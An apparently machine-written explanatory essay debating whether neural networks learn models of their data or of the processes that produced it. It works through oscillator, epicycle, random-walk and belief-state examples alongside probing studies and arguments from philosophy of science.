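# Models of data and models of what caused the data: are the world models of machine learning genuine?

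## The world, its measurements, and two kinds of model

In machine learning, a world model is a representation inside a trained system that corresponds to the process behind the data it learned from. The data are records of something, such as transcripts of board games, a planet's nightly coordinates, web pages or film. A neural network, which is a large adjustable function that a computer fits to examples, can become very good at predicting further records of the same sort. Researchers disagree about what such a network has learned. Some hold that it has only a model of the records, and others that it could not predict so well without a model of whatever produced them.

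An older failure shows why the difference matters. In *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*, Melanie Mitchell recalls a network that classified photographs of skin lesions as benign or malignant, and did well on pictures like those in its training set. Its makers noticed that a ruler in the picture made the answer "malignant" more likely. Rulers and malignancy did occur together in their photographs, presumably because doctors measure the lesions that worry them. The association was real in the data but was not a feature of skin cancer, so a clinic that put a ruler in every photograph could have expected many false alarms.

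Part of the difficulty is that "world model" has several definitions. Mitchell collects a number of them, some much more demanding than others. One requires only that internal representations simulate aspects of the external world, while another requires them to preserve the causal structure of the environment as far as the system's tasks call for it. In reinforcement learning, where systems learn by acting and receiving rewards, a world model is usually a separate component that predicts the next state of the environment from the current state and an action. Engineers deliberately include this component, so nobody disputes that it exists. The dispute is about networks that nobody designed to contain a model of anything, especially large language models (LLMs).

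### From the world to the output

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, give each part of the situation a letter. In slightly simplified form, their chain runs:

**W** (the world) → **α** (the observation function) → **X** (the data) → **Z** (activations inside the network) → **Y** (the output)

The observation function α is the process that turns a state of the world into a record X, such as taking a photograph, reading a thermometer or writing something down. The network takes in X as a list of numbers and computes its answer Y in stages. The numbers it computes along the way are its internal activations, Z.

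One example in the paper is a robot vacuum cleaner, where W is a living room, α a camera, X the image and Y the commands to the motors. Another is a network that reads handwritten digits. X is a 28 by 28 grid of greyscale pixels, or 784 numbers, and Y is a list of ten confidences, one for each digit. W includes many people with pens and paper, and nobody could write W or α as a formula. We still know something useful about W, which is that each person was trying to write one of ten digits.

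The part of W that produced the records is the data-generating process. A network trained only on records has access to this process only through X, and α usually discards a lot of information. The grid of pixels does not include the pen, for example, and two different situations can produce the same record. Much of the dispute is about how much of W could be inferred from X, and how much trained networks actually infer.

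Many records come from a system that changes over time. The system's state is its complete situation at one moment, and its dynamics are the rule that carries one state into the next. *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (2026) makes this distinction when it divides the subject into observation, state and dynamics. A system's state space is the set of all the distinct states it can be in. A dataset also has a state space. In a file of temperature readings, the states are patterns of recent readings, regardless of the weather at the time.

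### Reading and editing a network

Most of the networks in the dispute learned by next-token prediction. A token is a unit of the record, such as a word, a piece of a word, a character, or a move in a game. The network receives a sequence of tokens and outputs a probability for every token that might come next. Training then adjusts the network so that it would have given a higher probability to the token that actually came next. The procedure repeats this across the whole collection, without ever supplying a description of what the tokens are about.

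Researchers who suspect a world model look for it in Z. They usually train a probe, a simple function (typically a linear one) that reads a chosen quantity out of the activations. A successful probe shows that the activations carry the quantity, but not that the network uses it. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) warns that probes can succeed even on activations with no causal connection to the output. So researchers also make activation edits: they change some of the activations and check whether the output changes accordingly. They may add a chosen vector to the activations while the network runs, which *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) calls steering, or corrupt some activations and then restore them, which it calls patching.

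Li and colleagues use an early case to illustrate both tools. In 2017 Alec Radford and colleagues trained a network to predict the next character of Amazon reviews. They found a single neuron in it whose activation tracked whether a review was favourable as well as the best methods of the day could. Reading one neuron is about the simplest kind of probe. Radford and colleagues then fixed the neuron's value while the network generated text, and the text was negative when the value was zero and positive when it was one. Li and colleagues treat the neuron as a small model of the reviewer's feelings, which belong to W, although the network received only the text of reviews. They add that a later paper questioned the neuron's role in prediction, without a clear result.

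Interpretability papers often call such an edit an "intervention". In the study of causes, that word means a change to the world, and it is better kept for that meaning. Holding the neuron at zero changed the text the network produced, but it did not change any reviewer's mood.

### A spring and a pendulum

Suppose one weight slides back and forth on the end of a spring, and another swings on a string as a pendulum. A spring of stiffness k pulls its weight back with a force of k times the displacement x. Force equals mass times acceleration, so for a weight of mass m

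acceleration = −(k/m) × x.

Gravity does the pulling on the pendulum. If the swings are small and friction is negligible, a string of length L under gravity g gives

acceleration = −(g/L) × x.

*Simple Harmonic Oscillator, Classical Pendulum, and General Oscillations* (Williams, 2017) derives the equations of motion for both devices and notes that they have the same form. Each describes a steady oscillation, at √(k/m) radians per second for the spring and √(g/L) for the pendulum. If the spring has a stiffness of 4 newtons per metre and carries a 1-kilogram weight, and the pendulum's string is 2.45 metres long, k/m and g/L both equal 4. Both weights then oscillate at 2 radians per second, or one full swing about every 3.14 seconds.

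Now put a sensor in front of each device to record the position every tenth of a second, pull each weight 10 centimetres to one side, and let go. Both sensors will record 10.00, 9.80, 9.21, 8.25, 6.97 and so on. Any three neighbouring readings obey a simple rule. Between one reading and the next the oscillation advances by an angle t, here 2 × 0.1 = 0.2 radians, and

next reading = 2cos(t) × current reading − previous reading.

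The rule follows from the school formula cos(a + b) + cos(a − b) = 2 cos(a) cos(b), by which the readings before and after any given reading add up to a fixed multiple of it. The University of Pennsylvania's *Linear Prediction*, a set of lecture slides on the analysis of speech, gives the sine version. Since 2cos(0.2) is 1.9601, the rule for both devices is

next = 1.9601 × current − previous.

The third reading, for instance, is 1.9601 × 9.80 − 10.00 = 9.21. The rule does not include the width of the swing or the time recording began, because the first two readings already contain that information.

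A network that only applied this rule would predict every later reading from either device. No one could use a longer recording to find an error in its predictions or to tell which device was in front of the sensor.

Then somebody doubles the mass. On the spring, k/m falls from 4 to 2 and the rate drops to √2, or 1.41 radians per second. The pendulum keeps its rate, because a heavier weight feels a stronger pull of gravity and is harder to move in the same proportion, so that the mass cancels out. Halving the strength of gravity would have the opposite pattern of effects:

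| Change to the world | Weight on the spring | Pendulum |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.00 radians per second; multiplier 1.9601 | 2.00 radians per second; multiplier 1.9601 |
| Double the mass | 1.41 radians per second; multiplier 1.9800 | 2.00 radians per second; multiplier 1.9601 |
| Halve gravity | 2.00 radians per second; multiplier 1.9601 | 1.41 radians per second; multiplier 1.9800 |

We cannot tell from the number 1.9601 which column applies. If the device is the spring and somebody releases the heavier weight from 10 centimetres, the readings begin 10.00, 9.90, 9.60. The old rule predicts 9.41 for the third reading, and its later predictions are also wrong.

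A more flexible network could recalculate the multiplier from whatever readings it had. The three new readings give (9.60 + 10.00) / 9.90 = 1.98, and from then on the predictions are right again. But the network can make this correction only after the change has shown up in the readings. It has no more information than the rigid network for predicting what will happen when somebody doubles the mass.

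The rule is a model of the data, because it describes which records are likely, alone or given earlier records. The equation for the spring, in which k and m are separate quantities, is a model of the causes. It describes the process that produced the records, so it can also be used to predict what would happen if someone changed part of that process. Doubling the mass is an intervention, meaning a change to the world rather than an observation of it. Anyone who has k, m and the interval between readings can calculate 1.9601, but nobody can recover k and m from 1.9601. Even someone who already knew that the device was a spring could learn only the ratio of k to m, because 2 kilograms on a spring of 8 newtons per metre would leave exactly the same record. This example cannot show what richer data could reveal about causes in general.

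The example also separates representing a system's state from representing what causes its behavior, two things that the phrase "world model" tends to merge. The state of either oscillator at any moment is its position and velocity, and the last two readings determine both once the rate and the interval between readings are known. A network could therefore represent the true state of the weight at every instant, in a form that a probe could read, without representing anything about how the mass affects the motion.

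Real networks have done something similar. *How Do Transformers "Do" Physics?* (Kantamneni, Liu and Tegmark, 2024) trained 25 small transformers (the type of network behind current language models) on 5,000 computer-generated oscillations of 65 steps each, to predict the next position and velocity from the earlier ones. The rate and the time step varied from one series to another, so a network had to pick them up from the readings, as the flexible predictor above does. The paper then compared three standard methods with what the networks did. The best match was a method that uses a two-by-two matrix to turn the current position and velocity into the next. For a rate of 2 and a step of 0.1, the matrix's rows are (0.980, 0.099) and (−0.397, 0.980), and its two diagonal entries add up to the same 1.960 as before.

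Probes recovered this matrix from the activations better than they recovered the quantities behind the other two methods. Kantamneni and colleagues then replaced a layer's activations with ones reconstructed from the matrix alone, and 18 of the 25 networks still predicted better than guessing. When they built the replacement from an altered rate or time step, the predictions tended to follow the altered value. The results were weaker for oscillations damped by friction, and the researchers do not rule out that the networks used other methods alongside the matrix.

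So there is fair evidence that these networks computed with the rate of oscillation, which their input doesn't state explicitly. Yet the researchers generated the series from a formula that contains the rate but not k or m, so no probe could have found a mass in these networks. The same equation also describes a pendulum, a vibrating molecule and an alternating-current circuit.

Jacob Andreas, a computer scientist at MIT, has proposed a scale that ranks models like these by the questions they can help answer, and Mitchell explains it using the solar system. At the bottom is a look-up table of stored answers. Next comes a map, which can show which planet is nearest the Sun, and then an orrery, a clockwork model whose moving parts show where the planets will be tomorrow. At the top is a simulator that computes the gravitational forces. Only the simulator can help answer how the Earth's orbit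 would change if the Sun were five percent heavier, which is a larger version of the earlier question about doubling the mass. The rule with 1.9601 in it is like the orrery, because it can predict weights but can't help with that kind of question.

Opinions differ on how far up this scale a network can get by learning only from records. Sceptics hold that it can model only the records, so any "world" a probe finds inside it is the state space of its training data, not the process that produced the data. Others, including OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever, who calls text "a projection of the world", hold that predicting sufficiently varied records well enough requires a model of that process. Li and colleagues treat the question as one to settle by experiment. They define a world model as a relation between W, Z and Y that a given network either has or lacks, and the relation must pass certain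 tests to count as a world model.

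## The case that a learned model describes its data and not their causes

Sceptics often state their position in a single line. On Hacker News, a discussion forum popular with programmers, a user named slashdave dismissed one system with the words "This is a video model, not a world model." Longer versions vary, but the reasoning behind most of them has three steps:

1. Training scores a network only by comparing predicted records with actual ones. The best possible score goes to the distribution of the data itself, and no term in the score refers to the world.
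2. Different processes can produce the same records.
3. So what a trained network has learned is the state space of its data, and anyone who wants to call that "the world" needs a further argument.

### What training rewards

Engineers call the score the loss, and training tries to lower it. For next-token prediction the usual loss is the cross-entropy. Write p(x) for how often a record x occurs in the data and q(x) for the probability that the network gives it. Then, summing over all possible records,

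loss = −Σ p(x) log q(x).

This splits into two parts:

loss = −Σ p(x) log p(x) + Σ p(x) log [p(x)/q(x)].

The first part is the entropy of the data, which does not depend on the network. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far q is from p. The logarithm of a number is at most the number minus one, so Σ p log(q/p) ≤ Σ (q − p) = 0. The divergence is −Σ p log(q/p), so it is never negative. It equals zero only when q and p are the same, so the loss is lowest when the network's probabilities match the data exactly.

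Suppose a clerk records "wet" or "dry" every morning, and 70 percent of the entries are "wet". A model that gives "wet" a probability of 0.7 has an average log loss of 0.611, using natural logarithms. A model that gives it 0.5 has a loss of 0.693, and one that gives it 0.9 has a loss of 0.765. Now suppose that it rained on only 60 percent of the nights, and that after some of the others the clerk mistook water from a lawn sprinkler for rain. A probability of 0.7 still gives the lowest loss, because the loss is calculated from the entries, whether or not they match the weather.

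Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, makes this point about text. A language model is meant to approach the relative frequencies of passages in a language, so a high probability means that a passage is typical, not that it is correct. Aboulalaâ also distinguishes the frequencies in the training collection from those in everything people write, though p stands for both above. Only the training frequencies are available, and a network that matched them perfectly would give a probability of zero to any passage outside its collection. A real network also has a fixed design that in general cannot express the true distribution, so even unlimited text would only bring it to the closest distribution it can express.

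The formula implies that training cannot correct a network's predictions for contexts that never occur in its data, which helps the sceptic considerably. The probability of a passage is a product of next-token probabilities, so fitting whole passages is the same as fitting the prediction in every context, weighted by how often that context occurs. A context that never occurs has zero weight. If nobody doubled the mass in any recording of the spring, a network's prediction for a doubled mass has no effect on its loss.

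Alaswad, Alrahhal and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Need World Models for AGI*, build a larger case on the same premise. They contrast the cross-entropy objective with learning a function that takes the current state and an action and returns the next state. They accept that probes have found entities and spatial relations inside language models, but they argue that nothing in the training objective forces this structure to be causally consistent. For evidence, they invented FLUX, a game defined entirely by written rules, and turned the rules into a simulator. Agents trained in the simulator won about 79 percent of their games, against 11 percent for language models working from text. This is weak evidence for the premise, because the agents had the exact state of the game and practice at it, and the language models had neither. Those advantages could explain the gap, whatever the language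 models had learned from their training.

Premise 1 is a mathematical claim that everyone in the dispute can accept. But it concerns what training rewards, and a network may contain much that training does not explicitly reward. The loss for the oscillation networks had no term for a two-by-two matrix, yet Kantamneni and colleagues found fair evidence that the networks computed with one.

### Several processes behind one record

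The spring and the pendulum illustrate the second premise. svara, another Hacker News user, gives a different kind of example. A model trained on everyday sums might learn, instead of ordinary addition, a rule that wraps round at some enormous number N, as a clock wraps round at twelve. If N is a million, both rules give 5 for 2 + 3, but for 600,000 + 700,000 the wrapping rule gives 300,000 instead of 1,300,000. A comment under the forum post *Large language models learn to represent the world* gives a similar example from the board game Othello. Someone watching expert games could not rule out a set of rules that differs from the real ones only in whether it allows one poor move in one position, because experts would never play that move.

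More recordings of the same kind will never distinguish the spring from the pendulum, but records that somebody could collect would distinguish the rival rules of addition and Othello. For Othello, it would be enough to record random games alongside the expert ones. Premise 2 therefore sometimes applies only to a particular dataset and sometimes to observation in general. Alaswad and colleagues intend the broader objection when they discuss text. Because quite different situations can produce similar wording, they expect that more text alone may not settle which situation lay behind it.

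If the data fit several rules, something other than the data has to select one. Krishnan (2025) argues in *Epicycles All The Way Down* that more computer programs could print a given text than there are texts to print. He also cites Gold's theorem, which states that, for a rich enough class of rules, no learner that sees only positive examples is certain to settle on the right one. Which rule a real network learns depends on its inductive bias, the kind of rule it tends to adopt when its examples allow many. A bias towards simple rules would favour ordinary addition over the wrapping kind, but it would not help in choosing between the spring and the pendulum, whose equations are equally simple.

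The first two premises support step 3 if we read it modestly, as the claim that low loss is not by itself evidence that a network models the causes of its data. The burden of proof then falls on anyone who claims that the network has a world model. According to Mitchell, they would have to show that its representations capture something causal and abstract and are not just a large set of statistical associations.

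It doesn't follow that a network trained on records cannot contain a model of their causes at all. Even if two processes fit the records equally well, a network could have adopted the right one. In support of the more ambitious reading, slashdave added that "You cannot invent data." The user kingstnap replied by citing a paper about a puzzle in information theory. On the standard measures, a deterministic calculation cannot add information to its input, yet mathematicians reach new knowledge by reasoning from axioms they already had. Likewise, a network would not need to add anything to its records to work out a theory that they already support.

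### Models of data in the philosophy of science

Philosophers discussed the gap between records and the world well before machine learning researchers did. Suppes (1962), in *Models of Data*, argued that scientists compare a theory with what happens in the laboratory only through a hierarchy of models. A theory may contain continuous quantities or endless series of trials, whereas an experiment yields a finite list of results. Scientists therefore put the results into a form that they can test statistically against the theory, called a model of the data. The bottom level of the hierarchy consists of conditions, such as noise, lighting and odours, that an experimenter tries to keep from interfering and that never enter the formal analysis.

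Bogen and Woodward (1988), in *Saving the Phenomena*, distinguished more sharply between data and phenomena. Their best-known example is the melting point of lead. A chemist who measures it several times gets varying thermometer readings, and each reading depends on the thermometer, the purity of the sample and the chemist's eyesight as well as on the lead. The readings are data, while the melting point is a phenomenon, a stable feature of the world that other laboratories can detect with other equipment. Theories of matter explain why lead melts at that temperature, but not why a particular reading was slightly high.

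Claims about phenomena are subject to errors that don't affect claims about data. Woodward (1989) points out that someone can read every instrument correctly and still fail to control for a confounding factor, or mistake a peculiarity of the equipment for a real effect. The network that took rulers as a sign of skin cancer made this kind of error.

Modern sceptics can borrow this distinction, but it does not quite match theirs, because a phenomenon is not the same as its cause. A chemist can know the melting point of lead without knowing what happens among the atoms. Bogen and Woodward also held that scientists succeed in detecting phenomena through data, usually without observing them directly. In *"Saving the Phenomena" and Saving the Phenomena*, Bogen (2011) further argued that data can reveal causal mechanisms that register neither on our senses nor on any equipment. The philosophical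 origins of the argument therefore support its modest reading much better than its ambitious one.

### Coffee cups from a fixed set of angles

In machine learning, the argument has spread largely through forum threads, and many of the people who make it are anonymous. In one thread, a contributor with a background in physics and statistics asked readers to imagine a model trained on a billion photographs of coffee cups, all taken from the same few angles. The model learns to generate similar pictures one pixel at a time, each according to a probability that depends on the pixels before it. The results would look like photographs of solid cups, and viewers would credit the model with some grasp of three-dimensional objects. But the contributor claimed that the model must fail when asked for a cup from an angle outside the set, because the pixels do not contain the distance to the camera, the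 properties of the lens or the angle of the shot. The contributor contrasted this with a video game, whose program treats these as variables and can therefore draw the same scene from anywhere.

Other participants objected that image generators could already draw coffee through a macro lens, or a koala in a suit serving it at a political rally. The contributor answered that those systems, unlike the imagined model, had been trained on vast collections of images with all kinds of views. That answer is fair, and it also applies to the image generators of 2025 and 2026. A generated picture of a cup from below proves little if the training set contained many such pictures.

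Many image generators are diffusion models, which learn to turn images into random noise and back again. Quanta Magazine (2025) reports that these models are designed to copy their training images exactly, but in practice they blend elements of those images into coherent new ones. The physicist Giulio Biroli remarks that if they worked perfectly "they should just memorize". A perfect diffusion model would then be like a language model that matched its training text perfectly and could write nothing new. The loss rewards copying, so the novelty has to come from something else, such as the network's inductive bias. This is evidence against the view that a model of pixels can only replay its pixels. It is weak evidence that a model can show an object from an unseen angle, since a system could blend elements of a thousand cups without being able to show one of them from a new angle.

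Programs for view synthesis come closer to a test. They take photographs of a scene from some positions and draw it from others, often convincingly. They usually receive the camera's position along with each photograph, or another program works the positions out beforehand. This supports the contributor, since engineers supply information about the camera separately. But the second program can often work out the relative positions from the photographs alone, provided that they overlap and the object stays rigid, so the pixels do contain information about the angles. Recovering the angles requires an assumption about solid objects, which the engineers have built in and a network would have to acquire in some other way. None of these results comes from the experiment that the example calls for, which would involve training a generator from scratch on cups at fixed angles, with no other pictures,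 and then testing whether it can draw the cups from the angles left out.

The example also combines two problems of very different difficulty. Photographs at 30 and 60 degrees show most of the surface visible at 45, so a learner that treated the cup as one rigid object would have good evidence about the view in between. But if no photograph shows the underside, any system would have to guess whether it has a maker's mark or a hole, and so would a person. Others in the thread made this point with the far side of the Moon, which people could only speculate about for most of history.

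The contributor also sketched a proof. Each camera setting gives its own distribution of pixels, and if the covariance between most pairs of distributions is close to zero, then knowing one gives almost no information about another. The proof fails because covariance measures only linear dependence. Let x be −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability. The covariance between x and x² is exactly zero, but x determines x². The relation between two views of a cup is also complicated, so a low covariance would not show that the views are unrelated.

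### Accurate predictions from a wrong picture of the heavens

Sceptics have a historical precedent in Earth-centred astronomy, in which the planets moved on small circles (epicycles) whose centres travelled round larger circles (deferents). Ladyman and Nefdt note in *Are AI language models scientific models of language?* that the best of these models predicted the motions of the heavenly bodies to several significant figures, although the Earth is not at the centre.

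It is easy to see why epicycles worked if we treat the orbits of the Earth and Mars as circles around the Sun. The arrow that points from the Earth to Mars is the sum of two others:

(Earth to Mars) = (Sun to Mars) + (Earth to Sun).

Each arrow on the right has a fixed length and turns at a steady rate. Placing the second at the tip of the first gives an epicycle riding on a deferent. If we take the Earth's distance from the Sun as 1, the deferent has a radius of 1.52 and the epicycle a radius of 1. The real orbits are slightly elliptical, so astronomers had to add refinements. They recorded only directions in the sky, not distances, so circles with radii of 152 and 100 would have fitted their records equally well.

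The records did not determine how the bodies were arranged in space. In the traditional scheme, Venus always stayed nearer to us than the Sun and could never appear fully lit. In Kepler's, Venus goes round the Sun and so, as Ladyman and Nefdt explain, must show a full set of phases, as the Moon does. Galileo saw those phases through a telescope in 1610. But they did not single out Kepler's scheme, because they also occur in Tycho Brahe's compromise, in which the planets circle the Sun while the Sun circles the Earth.

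Krishnan applies the comparison to language models. He suggests that their makers keep adding the equivalent of epicycles to improve the predictions, and that the models never arrive at anything like the inverse-square law of gravity. But he also writes that next-token prediction has succeeded because it turned out to learn the right generative understanding, so his complaint is mainly about the edge cases where models fail.

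The comparison led to a long exchange between svara and a second user, godelski. In svara's view, epicycles are a correct model within limits, and we call them wrong only because they have been replaced by a better model that predicts more and is easier to teach. godelski answered that incorrect world models commonly make accurate predictions in science, and gave an example involving the physicist Freeman Dyson. Dyson once showed Enrico Fermi calculations that agreed well with experiment. Fermi rejected them at once, and years later the theory behind them turned out to be wrong. As Dyson told the story, Fermi asked how many adjustable numbers, or parameters, the calculations contained. Dyson said four, and Fermi quoted the mathematician John von Neumann as saying that he could fit an elephant with four parameters.

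Dyson's story and the epicycles show that a model can predict accurately with the wrong mechanism, but not that accurate models generally do, since Newton's theory also predicts the planets very well. The epicycles also did more than describe the records, because the ratio of 1.52 to 1 is a fact about the solar system. The old astronomers had in effect measured it without knowing what it was a ratio of.

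Ladyman and Nefdt make room for such intermediate cases. They use "modal structure" to mean facts about what could or would happen, as opposed to what did. On their account, even a bare data model of positions in the sky captures a little modal structure if its regularities carry over to new cases, and a theory of forces captures much more. They treat lasting predictive success as a sign that a model has some modal structure right, and successful intervention as a sign that it has causes right. This counts against the sceptic who sees only two categories. But they take language models to be models of language, which is also what the training data consist of. Whether these models also capture anything about the things people write about is a separate question.

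### The objection that scientists also have only measurements

The argument seems to prove too much. Physicists also have only readings, photographs and other people's reports to go on, yet we do not conclude that physics describes only readings. If people can work out the causes from records, it is hard to see why a network never could.

Sceptics usually give two replies. The first is that scientists intervene. godelski argued that observation is part of an experiment, but an experimenter also has to do something, and watching can't replace that. svara did not accept that the difference is fundamental, arguing that the habit of experimenting belongs to a higher-level model, the culture of physics, which developed through the success and failure of physical predictions.

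Both replies have a point. Doubling the mass shows whether a system is a spring or a pendulum, which watching alone does not. But the result of that experiment is also a list of numbers, and a network could train on it if somebody recorded when the mass changed. A large collection of scientific papers contains many such lists. Astronomers abandoned the old arrangement of the planets without moving one. They needed a new kind of record, which the telescope supplied. So the first reply identifies a real weakness of data that come only from watching, but not every network is limited to such data, and not every science depends on intervention.

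The second reply is that scientists understand their instruments. They know something about the observation function behind their records and can allow for it. A dermatologist knows what a ruler is for and would never mistake it for a symptom. *Models*, a paper in the philosophy of science, discusses a case that fits the earlier example closely. A pendulum can serve as an instrument for measuring gravity, with the formula

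g = 4π² × length / period².

With a string of 2.45 metres and a period of 3.14 seconds, g comes to 9.8 metres per second squared. A network given only the position readings could find the period as well as a physicist could, but it would not have the length, and nothing in the readings would favour the pendulum formula over the one for a spring. The paper adds that the formula rests on idealisations, such as a small swing, so a realistic measurement needs further corrections. On this account, the string and the weight serve as a measuring instrument only when combined with a sophisticated model of the apparatus.

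This second reply goes further than the first because it identifies something that many training sets lack. The file of positions does not include the fact that it came from a pendulum. But the physicist learned that fact by looking at the device, measured the length with a ruler and found the formula in a textbook, and these are more records. The physicist's advantage over the network is a wide range of records that bear on one another, including records of how other records were produced. This puts a network trained on a single column of numbers at a serious disadvantage, but it is much less clear that the same is true of a network trained on millions of books and web pages, some of which explain pendulums, rulers and the photographing of skin lesions.

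## The case that good prediction requires a model of the process

Researchers on the other side of the dispute start from how hard it is to predict such a varied collection well. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, gave the best-known statements of their view in two interviews in March 2023. He told NVIDIA's founder, Jensen Huang, that a network trained to predict the next word learns "some representation of the process that produced the text" (NVIDIA, *AI Opener*, 2023). He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that good next-token prediction requires an understanding of "the underlying reality" behind each token (*Ilya Sutskever*, 2023). He did not deny that this is statistics, but he argued that compressing the statistics of human writing requires working out what it is about people and the world that creates them.

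Ilya Sutskever gives the example of a detective novel in the transcript *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever* (2023). On the last page, the detective gathers everyone together to identify the culprit, and the next word is the culprit's name. A predictor can use grammar to narrow the next word to a name, and the earlier chapters to narrow it to a few characters, but it has to use the clues to do much better.

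A network could also beat chance by learning that the culprit is rarely the first suspect. It would have learned about the author's habits rather than the crime, but the crime is fictional, and those habits are part of the process that produced the text. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) argues more cautiously that because text contains many descriptions of actions and their consequences, a network trained to predict it may acquire implicit representations of the world.

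### The compression argument

Sutskever bases this expectation on data compression. If a model gives a record probability q, a good code stores that record in about −log₂ q bits, so a better predictor makes a smaller file. The clerk who writes "wet" on 70 percent of mornings makes 365 entries a year, which take 365 bits to store if each is a 0 or a 1. A code built on the correct probability needs about 322 bits. The cross-entropy loss is this file size per entry, in different units.

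In a talk transcribed in *On Ilya Sutskever's "A Theory of Unsupervised Learning"*, he imagines compressing two files, X and Y, together. A good enough compressor will use patterns in X to shorten Y, so

size(X and Y together) ≤ size(X) + size(Y),

and the difference measures the structure that the files share. The ideal compressor would find the shortest program that prints the data. The length of that program is the data's Kolmogorov complexity, K. For any other compressor C,

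K(X) ≤ size of X as compressed by C + length of the program for C + a constant,

because the compressed file together with its decompressor is itself a program that prints X. No algorithm can calculate K in general. Sutskever suggests that training a neural network is a small-scale version of the same search, since a network is a kind of computer and training looks for a program that it can run. This is an analogy, and he does not offer a proof that training finds the shortest program or anything close to it.

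Even the shortest program need not describe the causes. For one long recording of the spring, it would contain the opening readings and the multiplier 1.9601. Storing the stiffness and the mass separately would only make it longer. But suppose the file holds a thousand recordings from the same spring, each with a different weight, and each labelled with its mass. One program could store a thousand multipliers. A much shorter one could store the stiffness k once and calculate each multiplier from the label:

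multiplier = 2cos(0.1 × √(k/m)).

With k at 4 newtons per metre, this gives 1.9601 for 1 kilogram, 1.9800 for 2 and 1.9900 for 4. It also gives 1.9867 for 3 kilograms, even if nobody recorded that weight. Compression therefore favours a model of the process when the records are varied enough for such a model to save space. Sutskever's claim is about text, which is extremely varied.

### A walker on a line

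The compression argument is about saving space, but an older body of theory deals with what any perfect predictor must track, however much space it has.

Imagine a walker on a line of five positions, numbered 1 to 5 from left to right. At each step the walker moves left (L), moves right (R) or stays put (S), and may not step off either end. Every walk starts at position 3, and the record of a walk contains only the letters, not the positions.

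| Position | Legal next moves | Shortest illegal run of Ls | Shortest illegal run of Rs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | R, S | L | RRRRR |
| 2 | L, R, S | LL | RRRR |
| 3 | L, R, S | LLL | RRR |
| 4 | L, R, S | LLLL | RR |
| 5 | L, S | LLLLL | R |

Positions 2, 3 and 4 allow the same next moves, so a test of single moves cannot distinguish them. A test of two-move sequences can, because among these three positions LL is illegal only from 2 and RR is illegal only from 4.

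A predictive state is a class of histories that all give the same probabilities for everything that can follow. In symbols, histories h and h′ belong to the same class if

P(future | h) = P(future | h′) for every possible future.

If we care only about which moves are legal, h and h′ belong to the same class when they allow the same continuations. The histories S, RL and LSR all leave the walker at position 3, so they belong to the same class. Legal histories fall into five classes, one for each position.

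John Myhill and Anil Nerode proved the general result in the late 1950s. Two histories belong to the same class if they allow exactly the same continuations. A finite-state machine can tell legal sequences from illegal ones if and only if the number of classes is finite, and the smallest such machine has one state per class. Four states would not be enough for the legal walks here, because two histories that end at different positions would have to put the machine in the same state, and from then on it would treat them alike. The table contains a continuation that is legal after one of them and illegal after the other, so the machine would make a mistake.

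Training on next tokens can be enough to make a network learn these distinctions. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, prove that a model generates exactly the legal sequences of such a system if and only if it gets the legal next tokens right after every history. A network that confused positions 2 and 3 would make no error on the next move. But if that move were an L, one walker would be at the end of the line and the other would not, and the network would have lost the information it needed to predict the following move.

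The theorem requires a perfect predictor to separate histories that lead to different positions, but not to merge histories that lead to the same one. A table of all 28,821 legal ten-move walks from position 3, along with the shorter walks, would predict perfectly up to the tenth move without representing a position. Li and colleagues make this objection with noughts and crosses. A program could look up every sequence of moves and report the resulting board with perfect accuracy, and they see no use in saying that it has a model of the game.

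The theorem has to be combined with the compression argument here. Five states and a few rules take up far less room than 28,821 entries, and they still work on the eleventh move. A network too small to hold the table would have to either learn something more compact or make errors.

### "Causal states" and belief states

James Crutchfield, Cosma Shalizi and other physicists extended this kind of analysis from legal sequences to probabilities in a field called computational mechanics, which grew out of work on the limits of prediction in chaotic systems. They call predictive states "causal states" and the machine made of these states and their transitions an ε-machine. A result that Shalizi and Crutchfield published in 2001 applies to recurrent networks, which carry a summary of the past forward from one token to the next. Such a network can predict the next token as well as possible at every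 step only if its summary contains everything in the past that helps to predict the whole future.

The word "causal" is misleading here. In the study of causes, it refers to what would happen if somebody intervened, but Crutchfield and Shalizi's definition uses only the probabilities of later records given earlier ones. The spring and the pendulum in front of their sensors have the same causal states, which contain no information about what doubling the mass would do.

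Prediction is more complicated when the record does not determine the current state. Suppose the walk is equally likely to start at any of the five positions, and the walker chooses with equal probability among the legal moves. A perfect predictor needs a probability for each position and must update these probabilities after every move. After an L, it multiplies the probability of each position by the chance of moving left from there, which is 0 at position 1, 1/3 at positions 2 to 4 and 1/2 at position 5. It then shifts the results one place to the left and rescales them to add to 1.

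| Moves so far | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 | Position 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1/5 | 1/5 | 1/5 | 1/5 | 1/5 |
| L | 2/9 | 2/9 | 2/9 | 3/9 | 0 |
| LL | 2/7 | 2/7 | 3/7 | 0 | 0 |
| LLL | 2/5 | 3/5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| LLLL | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each row is a belief state, a set of probabilities over the hidden states of the process given the record so far. The line has only five positions, but a perfect predictor has to distinguish more than five belief states, so predicting a process can require more states than running it.

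### Belief states inside transformers

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, looked for belief states in small transformers. They generated the training data with hidden Markov models, machines like the walker that move at random between hidden states and emit a token at each move. The first machine had three hidden states and emitted the letters A, B and C. A belief about three states can be drawn as a point in a triangle, where each corner represents certainty about one state. For this machine, the points that a perfect predictor would pass through form a fractal.

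The researchers trained a transformer to predict the next letter, then fitted a linear probe from 64 of its internal activations to the correct belief for each input. The probe reproduced the fractal, which emerged gradually as the transformer trained. The probe also worked on inputs left out of the fitting. When the researchers shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, the picture collapsed to the centre of the triangle, so a probe could not have produced the fractal from arbitrary activations.

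The second machine is a better test of whether a network keeps more information than it needs to predict the next token. It emits two random bits, then a third that is 1 if exactly one of the first two was 1, and repeats. It has five hidden states but 36 belief states, many of which give identical predictions for the next bit. Shai and colleagues measured how far apart the network's representations of different beliefs were. The distances between the correct beliefs explained 95 percent of the variation in these measurements, while the distances between next-bit predictions explained only 31 percent. The probe needed the activations of all the layers together, because no single layer contained the whole pattern.

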